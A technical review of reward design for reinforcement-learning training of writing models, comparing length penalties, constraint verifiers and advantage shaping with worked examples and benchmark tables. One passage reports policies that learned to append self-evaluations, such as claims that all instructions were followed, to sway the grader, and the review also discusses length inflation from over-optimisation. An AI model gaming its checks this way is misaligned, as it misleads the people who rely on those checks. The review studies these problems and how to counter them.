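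The schedule of harder references added less than the comparisons did. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model scored 83.41 with no schedule, 83.83 with a fixed one and 84.49 with the adaptive one. The standard deviations across repeated evaluations were between 0.2 and 0.5, so the gain from fixed to adaptive is modest. The schedule may help mainly by avoiding references that are far too strong.

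The full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 87.23 on WritingBench. This score isn't comparable with ACE-RL's 78.57, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 73.16 in one paper and 57.04 in the other. The ablation does suggest that ACE-RL's holistic judge was a weak baseline. It scores each text on its own, as in the second row of the table, and Chen and colleagues did not test the pairwise version.

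Writing-RL has no length reward. Its judge is told to ignore length and to treat a severely repetitive text as the loser. This avoids an explicit trade-off between length and quality, but it relies on the judge's ability to disregard length. Lei and colleagues used only the quality score from LongBench-Write, so their results on it don't show whether the texts were too long.

### UniCreative: different length penalties for long and short tasks

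In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a critic model writes five criteria for each prompt, and a judge uses them to choose between two responses. The criteria are broader than ACE-RL's constraints. For a wedding blessing, they are emotional resonance, originality, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language. It would be hard for a verifier to mark these as met or not met, but a judge can use them to compare two blessings.

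No reference texts are necessary, because each rollout's opponent is another rollout for the same prompt, chosen at random from a group of six. The total reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + R_{\text{struct}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{rel}}$ is 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. $R_{\text{struct}}$ subtracts 5 if the policy writes a long piece without first writing a plan, or writes a plan for a short one. The length term depends on the type of task:

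$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} -\min\big(\lambda_l \max(\theta_{\min} - L,\ 0),\ 5\big) & \text{for long tasks} \\ -\min\big(\lambda_s \max(L - \theta_{\max},\ 0),\ 5\big) & \text{for short tasks} \end{cases}$$

A story can lose reward only for being too short, and a slogan only for being too long. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because they saw policies drift towards thin stories and wordy slogans. They don't give values for the thresholds $\theta$ or the rates $\lambda$.

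The sizes of the penalties make this reward trade quality against length very differently from ACE-RL's. A win is worth 4 points more than a loss, and the maximum penalty is 5. A story far below the minimum length therefore scores −3 even if it wins its comparison, which is worse than the −2 for a story of adequate length that loses. Quality can make up for a small shortfall but not a severe one. The length term doesn't penalize overlong stories, so only the judge can discourage padding. The minimum also appears to be the same for all long tasks, so the reward cannot directly enforce a request for exactly 2,000 words.

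With random opponents, a group always contains some signal. If the judge is consistent, the best of the six always wins and the worst always loses. The other results depend partly on luck. For example, the second-best response has a one-in-five chance of meeting the best and scoring −2.

This setup also makes the training curve hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues cite the rising average reward, which reached about 0.3 for the two larger models, as the strongest evidence that the method works. But when rollouts compete only with each other, wins and losses should balance, so the average of $R_{\text{rel}}$ should stay near zero however well the policy writes. The other two terms are never positive, so an average of 0.3 would require the judge to pick the rollout being scored over its opponent at least 57.5% of the time. That looks like a bias towards the rollout's position in the prompt,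 which would mostly cancel out in the advantages. The rise in average reward probably reflects fewer penalties or a growing bias, and is little evidence that the writing improved.

The 8-billion-parameter model did improve on outside measures. Its WritingBench score rose from 77.11 to 82.42, and its share of excellent ratings on a set of short Chinese greetings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Its accuracy in deciding when to plan also rose, from 74.5% to 91.4%. Wei and colleagues call this ability emergent, although the 5-point penalty trains it directly. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on the same decision fell from 64.7% to 56.8%, not far above guessing.

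A table labelled as an ablation study in *UniCreative* compares models with and without thinking and reinforcement learning. No experiment removes the criteria, the planning penalty or the length penalty, so the paper provides no direct evidence that one-sided length penalties work better than two-sided ones.

UniCreative can be roughly compared with ACE-RL because the two papers list identical WritingBench scores for 15 other models. At 4 billion parameters, ACE-RL reached 82.56 and UniCreative 77.36. On length requirements, ACE-RL's score rose from 75.14 to 84.50 and UniCreative's from 70.93 to 77.92. ACE-RL's advantage on length may be due to training with a target for each prompt instead of a general minimum. But UniCreative was also trained on short forms, and its responses could not exceed 4,000 tokens in training. The two papers' scores for the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model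 also differ by six points, more than the gap between the two methods at 4 billion.

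## RLMR: a penalty that puts every violation below average

ACE-RL's reward lets a story make up for breaking a word limit by meeting other constraints. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) is designed to prevent this. It trains models for creative writing with a writing reward model and a verifier. If a response breaks any constraint, a penalty lowers its reward below its group's average, so GRPO makes it less likely however well it reads.

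The RLMR paper opens with a request for an advertising slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that obeys both rules, and 9.0 to one that has 16 words and starts with "eXperience". Training on these scores alone would favour the slogan that breaks the rules.

The usual remedy is to average the writing score with a pass-or-fail score for compliance. If both run from 0 to 1, a response that fails can't outscore one that passes, but it can score above the group's average. Suppose three of four responses exceed a word limit. Their writing scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the response within the limit has 0.5. The combined rewards are 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.39. The overlong response with a reward of 0.45 is above that mean, so GRPO reinforces it.

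### Deriving the penalty

A fixed penalty can leave a violating response above average because it also lowers the mean. If seven of the eight responses in a group lose a point, the mean falls by seven-eighths of a point, so those seven drop by only an eighth of a point relative to it. Liao and colleagues therefore calculate a new penalty for each group.

Take a group of $n$ responses with an average writing reward of $\bar r$, of which $k$ break a constraint. Each of these $k$ violators loses $\delta$, which lowers the group's mean to $\bar r - k\delta/n$. Let $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ be the highest writing reward among the violators. To put that response at least a margin $\gamma$ below the new mean, $\delta$ must satisfy:

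$$r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} - \delta \;\le\; \bar r - \frac{k\delta}{n} - \gamma$$

Moving the $\delta$ terms to one side gives:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,(r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} - \bar r + \gamma)}{n-k}$$

The other violators lose the same amount from a lower or equal starting point, so they end up below the mean too.

In the paper's worked example, three responses have writing rewards of 8, 8 and 3, a total of 19. Only the second breaks a constraint, and the margin is 1. The formula gives $\delta = (3 \times 8 + 3 \times 1 - 19)/2 = 4$, and the mean after the deduction is 5. The advantages change as follows:

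| Response | Verifier | Writing reward | Advantage before | Reward after penalty | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | pass | 8 | +0.71 | 8 | +1.39 |
| Second | fail | 8 | +0.71 | 4 | −0.46 |
| Third | pass | 3 | −1.41 | 3 | −0.93 |

The second response is now exactly one point below the mean. It still ranks above the third, which obeys every constraint but is poorly written. The method guarantees negative advantages for responses that violate a constraint. It doesn't guarantee positive advantages for responses that comply, although Liao and colleagues write as if it did.

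If the violators are already far enough below the mean, the formula gives a negative $\delta$, which would raise their rewards. The paper prevents this by requiring $\delta$ to be positive. The experiments generally use a margin of 0.5.

### When few responses comply

The penalty grows quickly as fewer responses comply, because of the $n-k$ in the denominator. Liao and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt. Suppose seven of them break a constraint and have writing rewards of 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5, while the only compliant one has a reward of 3. The penalty is then 21 points. The compliant response gets an advantage of 2.61, although it's the worst written of the eight, and the best violator gets −0.08.

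Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every violating response has a negative advantage, a lone compliant response must have a positive one. This may teach compliance quickly, but writing quality has almost no influence in such groups. Quality matters more when several responses comply.

When all eight fail, $n-k$ is zero and no penalty works. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the best-written violation would still be above average. Liao and colleagues discard these groups and sample new prompts instead. They also discard groups whose rewards are all very high or all very low. The policy therefore learns nothing from a constraint it always breaks, which may be the one on which it most needs training.

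Unlike a learned multiplier, this penalty can't lag behind the policy's behaviour, and it applies to individual texts instead of an average.

### A trade-off in both directions

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B. The writing reward model was trained on 200,000 human comparisons, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-72B. In the table, WriteEval is a set of 890 mostly Chinese writing tasks that Liao and colleagues assembled. Its score is how often Claude 4 Opus preferred the model's response to the best of six responses from stronger models. ComplexBench tests instructions that combine several constraints, and IFEval tests constraints that a program can check.

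| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Verification only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

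The preprint's text gives the second WritingBench score as 6.35, but its table has 7.05, and the published version uses 7.05 throughout.

Training with only the writing reward improved the model's writing but made it worse at following complex instructions. Training with only verification had the opposite effect. The verification-only model gained a lot on ComplexBench but didn't improve on IFEval, so the ComplexBench gain may partly reflect that benchmark's scoring method, which resembles the verifier's checklist.

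The policy trained only on the writing reward scored highest on the reward model, but Liao and colleagues got better WritingBench results with each of the two mixed rewards. The writing-only policy's responses also grew to over 1,400 tokens on average. This looks like over-optimisation, and it suggests that constraints can protect writing quality as well as compliance. Part of the difference in WritingBench results may come from the benchmark's criteria, which can cover the user's requirements. The responses were also short for long-form writing, although training allowed up to 14,000 tokens.

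Most of RLMR's lead over simple averaging on WritingBench depends on discarding uninformative groups: the lead is 0.80 points with that step and 0.21 without it. The penalty seems to help instruction following more, since the version that keeps all groups leads by about four points on ComplexBench and three on IFEval. Liao and colleagues don't specify whether the averaging baseline also discarded uninformative groups. If it didn't, the leads of the version that keeps all groups are the fairer measure of the penalty.

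They compared RLMR with averaging on three more models:

| Model | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, average | 6.43 | 10.22% | 74.78% | 85.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, RLMR | 7.81 | 17.18% | 80.21% | 87.79% |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 7.61 | 26.64% | 77.16% | 83.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMR | 8.13 | 31.69% | 82.01% | 86.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average | 5.68 | 1.46% | 53.91% | 56.38% |
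| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RLMR | 7.41 | 3.57% | 52.35% | 60.94% |

RLMR scores higher than averaging in 15 of 16 comparisons across the four models, with the exception of ComplexBench for the DeepSeek model. The averaging baseline is a little suspicious, since it gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen a lower WritingBench score than the 32-billion one. The paper's table also omits these three models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much either method improved them.

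Human annotators then compared responses to 200 WriteEval tasks. They preferred RLMR to the writing-only model in 45.5% of cases and to the averaging baseline in 33.5%. They could also declare a tie, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that RLMR lost. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure and may count ties in some way.

### Is a near miss a failure?

The verifier lists the constraints in a request, checks each one, and passes a response only if it meets them all. Liao and colleagues argue that partial compliance in creative writing is in practice the same as complete failure. They also worry that a proportional score, like ACE-RL's, would teach the policy to trade one constraint for another. Treating partial compliance as failure is reasonable for a slogan that has to fit on a banner.

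In one of the RLMR paper's own case studies, however, whoever graded the letters preferred the one that broke a strict rule. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with one prescribed sentence at the start of the body and another at the end, both word for word. The writing-only model left out the first sentence and got 3 points, while the averaging model included both in a formulaic letter and got 2.

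The all-or-nothing rule, like any pass-or-fail mark, also treats small and large violations the same. Only the writing reward separates them, so if the reward model gives longer text higher scores, training will suppress a response far over a word limit less than one barely over it.

Verifier errors are also damaging. If the second response in the worked example had actually met its constraints, one wrongly reported violation would have changed its advantage from at least 0.71 to −0.46. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models judge single constraints correctly, using hard cases such as word counts for particular paragraphs. Accuracy ranged from 82% for Qwen3-32B to 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 93.5% when it could write and run small programs to count things. Even at 93.5%, a response that meets five constraints would pass all five checks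 only about 71% of the time if errors are independent. With a proportional score, one such error would remove a fifth of the marks for constraints.

RLMR reduces one source of error by having a program count the words and requiring the verifier to accept that count. The verifier's prompt also includes a warning about responses that evaluate themselves. That seems wise, because RLMR's letter for the doctor ends with a note describing the letter as full of warmth and care. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw a policy add claims such as "all instructions are followed" during training at Meta. They added a criterion against self-evaluation to every rubric and report that this solved the problem.

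### Conflicting experiments

He et al. also compared reward rules by training Llama 4 Maverick on rubrics. The model averaged 58.1% on their benchmark with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% with a proportional reward and 51.4% before training. They report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average 52.8%. The benchmark counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which could favour the all-or-nothing reward.

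Wen and colleagues, whose first author also worked on RLMR, got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-8B with three rules:

| Reward | Average of four benchmarks | Test instructions with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.2 | 7.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 49.4 | 14.2% |
| Proportional | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| Graded | 55.2 | 19.6% |

The all-or-nothing reward came last even on the share of instructions followed completely, which is what it rewards. The match between reward and benchmark therefore can't fully explain the Meta result.

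A better explanation may be how often each model succeeded before training. Maverick met every criterion about half the time, so almost every group of eight would contain a success. At Qwen3-8B's rate of 7.2%, more than half of the groups would contain none, assuming equally hard prompts, and the policy would learn nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward. *Light-IF* (2025) provides some support, describing a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose accuracy stagnated under a sparse reward and rose smoothly under a denser one.

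Partial credit can also keep a policy from learning every constraint. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints. When one was much easier at the start, half credit for meeting it could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. Responses that met only the easy constraint were common and scored above average, so training made them more common and crowded out the rare responses that met both. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. Initial difficulty doesn't fully predict which reward will work, though, because in some cases with one easy and one hard constraint, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

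Long texts probably make the all-or-nothing rule harder to use. If a report has ten constraints and the policy independently meets each one 80% of the time, about 11% of its reports will pass. About 40% of groups of eight reports would have none that pass, and RLMR would discard those groups.

### Softer versions of the rule

The graded reward of Wen and colleagues gives credit for near misses without letting them replace full compliance. A violated constraint scores $e^{-3v}$, where $v$ is the relative size of the violation. If $v$ is measured against a 2,000-word limit, a text of 2,200 words scores 0.74 and one of 4,000 words scores 0.05. The reward for a response is:

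$$R = \frac{m + \bar g}{N}$$

Here $m$ is the number of constraints fully met, $N$ is the total, and $\bar g$ is the average score of the violated ones. Since $\bar g$ is always below 1, meeting one more constraint is worth more than any number of near misses. Averaging the graded scores of all constraints instead lowered the benchmark average from 55.2 to 53.5, barely better than the proportional reward.

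Another option is to make only some constraints decisive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or partly misses two, while other criteria only adjust the score. RLMR's verifier already labels one constraint in each request as core, but the penalty doesn't use that label.

A designer can also limit the damage from false alarms. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto that cancels a positive preference reward but never makes it negative. Applying this veto to the advantages in the worked example would change the second response's advantage from 0.71 to 0 instead of −0.46. If the verifier was wrong, the policy would lose one good example but wouldn't learn to avoid it. But training would also no longer push the policy away from real violations.

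When every response in a group fails, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) rewrites the instruction instead of discarding the group. It removes the constraints that a response missed, so the failed response becomes a correct answer to an easier request. This recovers some training signal, but the policy still gets no example of how to meet the constraint it missed.

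## GR³ and QGLAS: shortening answers while keeping their quality

In RLMR, a response that breaks a constraint gets a negative advantage however well it is written. This makes sense for a word limit that the user has set. But many users set no limit, and then the designer only wants to stop answers from growing during training, as they tend to when the grader gives longer answers higher scores. A long answer is not a failure in that case, and treating it as one may teach the policy to write worse.

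Two methods from 2026 try to shorten answers without lowering their quality. Most earlier methods add a length term to the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which instead multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), which leaves the reward unchanged and adds a bonus to the advantage.

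### Adding to the reward or multiplying it

Let $R$ be the quality reward and $S$ a score that is higher for shorter responses. An additive method trains on $R + \lambda S$. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean, this becomes:

$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda (S - \mu_S)$$

The second term doesn't contain $R$, so a response gets the same reward for being short whether it is good or bad. Suppose a full report on flood defences has a quality of 0.6 and a shortness score of 0.5, while a two-line reply has a quality of 0.1 and a shortness score of 1. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the report scores 1.2 and the reply 1.3. A smaller $\lambda$ would put this report ahead, but the length term could still decide the order of two reports of similar quality. When Li and colleagues tried additive penalties, responses shrank quickly and the quality reward suffered at every weight they tested.

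In mathematics, a designer can avoid this by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Essays can't be sorted into correct and incorrect, so Li and colleagues tried applying the length penalty only when the quality reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tested, the policy ended with a lower quality reward than under ordinary GRPO, and its responses became shorter than the original model's typical length.

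Multiplying avoids the need for a threshold. The report now scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and the two-line reply $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$. After subtracting the mean, the reward splits into three parts:

$$\mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) \;+\; R\,(S - \mu_S) \;-\; \text{Cov}(R, S)$$

The last part, the covariance of quality and shortness, is the same for every response in the group. The middle part multiplies the length signal by $R$, so it adds little for brevity when a response is poor and nothing when its reward is zero.

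Li and colleagues conclude that length control is weak when rewards are low and grows stronger as the policy improves. That holds for a poor response in a group with better ones. But if all the responses are equally poor, $R$ is a common factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, as it does the multiplier in *LACONIC*. A group in which every report has a reward of 0.1 is then pushed towards brevity as strongly as one in which every report has a reward of 0.9.

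### GR³'s scaling factor and calibration

GR³ compares each response's length $\ell_i$ with the average length $\bar\ell$ in its group:

$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i / \bar\ell}$$

With $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, a response twice that length keeps 60%, and a response half that length keeps 86%.

Because GR³ uses the group's average length as its baseline, the baseline is longer for a question that needs a long answer. It also means GR³ has no target length, so if every answer to a prompt grows by half, none of the factors changes. If a user asks for 3,000 words, GR³ gives a 2,500-word response a higher reward than a 3,000-word one unless the quality reward penalises the shortfall. A target-length reward like LongWriter-Zero's would penalise it directly.

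If $\alpha$ is too large, even excellent responses get negative advantages. Ideally, every response with the highest reward in its group would keep a positive advantage, but Li and colleagues show that this is impossible when nearly all responses have that reward. The longest of them must then score no higher than the group's average. They settle for protecting a hypothetical response with the highest reward and average length:

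$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \;\ge\; \text{mean}(\hat R)$$

At the start of training, they measure how often groups satisfy this condition for various values of $\alpha$, then choose the largest value for which almost all groups do, for example 99.9%. When all responses in a group have the highest reward, the condition fails unless they are also equally long, so the method discards those groups.

### Results with a preference reward

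Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps with thinking switched off. To compute the reward, they subtracted a Skywork reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the response, then applied the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the difference. They tested the models on AlpacaEval with length correction, and on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests whose scores are not corrected for length. Average token counts are in brackets.

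| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers, while GR³ kept them much closer to their original length and scored at least as high. The AlpacaEval results are more persuasive, because the smaller model's length-corrected score was lower after ordinary GRPO than before training. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ solved 60.1% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition using 7,923 tokens on average, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO.

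The value of $\alpha$ was 0.33 in mathematics but only 0.00133 in the chat experiments. With the smaller value, a response twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. It is surprising that such a small penalty could halve the length of the answers.

The sigmoid probably explains why answers in the training curves first became longer and then shorter. Early in training, when the policy is about as good as the reference, a one-point lead in the raw score raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, so length hardly matters. If the policy later leads by seven points, the reward is 0.9991, and an eighth point raises it only to 0.9997, which is less than the reward lost by doubling the length. The penalty would therefore start to matter only after the policy had clearly overtaken the reference.

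### GRLC: an additive method with a quality check

NVIDIA had introduced another method, Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on one of its language models. During preference training, the model's outputs grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning, although the grader was given only the final answers.

GRLC measures the reasoning and the answer separately. For each, it gives the shortest in the group a score of 1 and the longest a score of 0:

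$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

It subtracts the group's average from these scores, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to a quality reward based on a five-point scale. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 points, and so does the one with the shortest answer, but only if its quality reaches the 80th percentile of the group.

A response that is shortest in both parts therefore scores one point more than a response that is longest in both, plus up to one more point if its quality is high. The score gap is the same whether the shortest and longest responses differ by ten words or a thousand. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a 30% reduction in verbosity with no loss of accuracy.

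NVIDIA still uses length penalties of this kind. It strengthened them while training *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small model for conversation, after the model's reasoning and answers both grew longer. Repeatedly tightening and loosening the controls gave better accuracy than keeping them tight, which suggests that constant pressure was reducing quality somewhat.

### How a bonus can reverse another response's advantage

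Both GR³ and GRLC change the rewards before GRPO computes the advantages. Since every advantage depends on the group's mean, a bonus for one response lowers the advantages of the others. Take four responses with similar rewards, and give the last two a bonus of 0.06 for being short:

| Response | Quality reward | Distance from mean | Reward with bonus | New distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
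| First | 0.82 | +0.03 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Second | 0.80 | +0.01 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.78 | −0.01 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.82 | 0 |

The bonuses raise the mean from 0.79 to 0.82. The second response's reward is unchanged, but it is now below average, so training would suppress it. Its advantage, after division by the standard deviation, falls from +0.45 to −1.41. Training would reinforce only the third response, which was below average in quality.

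A response without a bonus goes from a positive to a negative advantage if its original lead over the mean reward is smaller than the average bonus. Here the lead is 0.01 and the average bonus is 0.03. With pass-or-fail rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same bonuses would not change the sign of any advantage, because the gaps between rewards are much larger.

A large enough length penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative, even with pass-or-fail rewards. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to a mathematics problem, three of them correct. A length penalty reduces the reward of the longest correct answer from 1 to 0.2, and its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17. *DRPO* therefore compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also computes a separate length advantage among the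 correct answers, then multiplies it by the share of answers that are correct, so that length matters less on hard problems. Neither method transfers directly to essays, which have no set of correct answers.

To measure how common these reversals are with graded rewards, Weng and colleagues applied GR³'s scaling factor, with $\alpha = 0.3$, to stored responses from training runs. The sign of the advantage changed for 5.08% of responses with a reward model, 18.56% with a rubric and 11.54% with a language model's overall score, an average of 11.73%. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail in four ways, the average fell to 0.30%. The conversion isolates the effect of graded rewards, though a policy trained on pass-or-fail rewards from the start would have written different responses.

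### QGLAS: a bonus for short responses that are already above average

QGLAS first computes each advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

Only responses with a positive $A_i$ can receive it. The reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the average length of these above-average responses, and $h_i$ depends on how much shorter than that a response is:

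$$h_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{0.5}\,\text{clip}\Big(\dfrac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\ 0,\ 0.5\Big) & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response 10% shorter than the reference has an $h_i$ of 0.2, and one at least 50% shorter has the maximum of 1. Responses longer than the reference get neither a bonus nor a penalty.

Adding the bonus does not change the sign of $A_i$. If $A_i$ is positive, the bonus is zero or more, so the total stays positive. If $A_i$ is zero or negative, $h_i$ is zero, so the total equals $A_i$.

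The strength $\lambda_g$ varies by group. Let $s_{\text{all}}$ be the highest reward minus the 25th percentile, and let $s_+$ be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards among the above-average responses. In the main experiments, which don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the strength is:

$$\lambda_g = s_{\text{all}}\Big[\beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\Big(1 - \min\Big\{\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}},\ 1\Big\}\Big)\Big]$$

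With division, $\lambda_g$ is also divided by the standard deviation. The usual settings are $\beta_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.6$, so the strength halves as the above-average responses go from being tied to being as far apart as $s_{\text{all}}$.

In the group above, suppose the first response has 2,400 words and the second 1,600. The reference is 2,000 words, so the second response is 20% shorter and has an $h_i$ of 0.4. With $s_{\text{all}} = 0.045$ and $s_+ = 0.02$, the strength is 0.021 and the bonus is about 0.008. The second response's advantage rises from 0.010 to 0.018. The first response's advantage stays at 0.030, and the advantages of the other two stay negative however short those responses are.

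If the second response were shorter still, it could rank above the first. QGLAS allows this kind of reordering among above-average responses, but it rarely happens when the quality difference is clear. With the reward model, the order changed for 12.3% of pairs in the 20% closest in quality and for none in the 20% furthest apart.

QGLAS depends on a sound quality reward. If the grader scores longer reports higher, a report may fall just below average only because it is concise. QGLAS would give that report no bonus, whereas GR³ could lift it above average. A sign reversal can therefore correct a biased score as well as override a sound one. Weng and colleagues accept this limit and treat a faulty quality reward as a separate problem.

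### The comparison at equal compression

Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses to each prompt. The 13,000 prompts cover writing, decisions and instruction following, and come from the earlier paper *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, which has the same first author. They used a variant of GRPO and the same Skywork reward model as Li and colleagues.

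The table compares each method with quality-only training, which has no length control. The share of the gain kept is the method's improvement over the starting model, divided by the improvement from quality-only training. All the length-controlled policies shown wrote 31% to 34% fewer tokens than the quality-only policy. IFBench tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The next two columns are parts of Arena-Hard-v2, judged by GPT-4.1.

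| Policy | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 | – |
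| Quality only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 37.3 | 49.2 | 77.9 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

QGLAS scored higher than GR³ and GRLC on every benchmark for both models. The Qwen3-4B results are averages over three training runs, and QGLAS scored highest in each. The GLM-4.7-Flash results come from only one run per method. In direct comparisons between the Qwen3-4B policies, the judge model preferred QGLAS to both other methods. A second judge model ranked the methods in the same order, but no human readers evaluated the answers.

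The average over the three benchmarks hides a loss on IFBench. Quality-only training, which has no length control, lowered the IFBench score by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 12.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS lowered it by about one more point. Training with only a writing reward had a similar effect in the RLMR experiments. The reward model seems to be responsible, since quality-only training raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score to 33.1 with a rubric and to 32.9 with an overall judge. With each of these two rewards, QGLAS kept 99.4% of the average gain and cut length by 28% to 29%.

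For Qwen3-4B, almost all of the average gain came from creative writing, where quality-only training added 31.7 points. QGLAS exceeded 100% only because it scored even higher on that benchmark.

Some of the gain on hard prompts may also reflect the judge's preference for longer answers. Quality-only training raised Qwen3-4B's score on these prompts by 5.4 points, but by only 1.6 after Arena-Hard's length correction. With the correction, QGLAS scored 17.3, the quality-only policy 16.6 and GR³ 14.1, which is below the untrained model's 15.0. The difference between QGLAS and the quality-only policy is within the margin of error.

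The token counts include both the model's thinking and its final answer. A third fewer tokens could therefore mean a shorter report, less reasoning before a report of the same length, or some of each. This matters for long-form writing because the reader sees only the report.

### Quality at other lengths

Weng and colleagues also varied the strength of each method on Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of the quality gain kept, with the reduction in tokens in brackets:

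| Strength | QGLAS | GR³ | GRLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 111.3% (13.8%) | 94.1% (17.3%) | 94.4% (16.3%) |
| Mild | 110.3% (25.5%) | 82.8% (22.9%) | 83.5% (22.6%) |
| Main comparison | 102.0% (32.4%) | 75.5% (32.9%) | 74.9% (31.6%) |
| Strong | 80.9% (38.7%) | 73.2% (37.3%) | 67.2% (37.2%) |
| Strongest | 74.1% (46.0%) | 45.4% (49.1%) | 53.5% (46.9%) |

Mild pressure from QGLAS to shorten answers improved the average score, mostly through better creative writing. Quality fell steeply once answers were shortened by more than about a third. In the main comparison, QGLAS shortened answers by close to the most it could without reducing quality, so halving their length would make them worse.

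### How much of the loss comes from sign reversals

Sign reversals explain some of GR³'s loss. Weng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and changed only the advantages whose signs had reversed. Setting those advantages to zero increased the retained share of the gain from 75.5% to 86.8%, while restoring the original quality advantages increased it only to 80.0%. Perhaps the quality differences in these cases were often too small to be reliable, so it was better not to learn from them.

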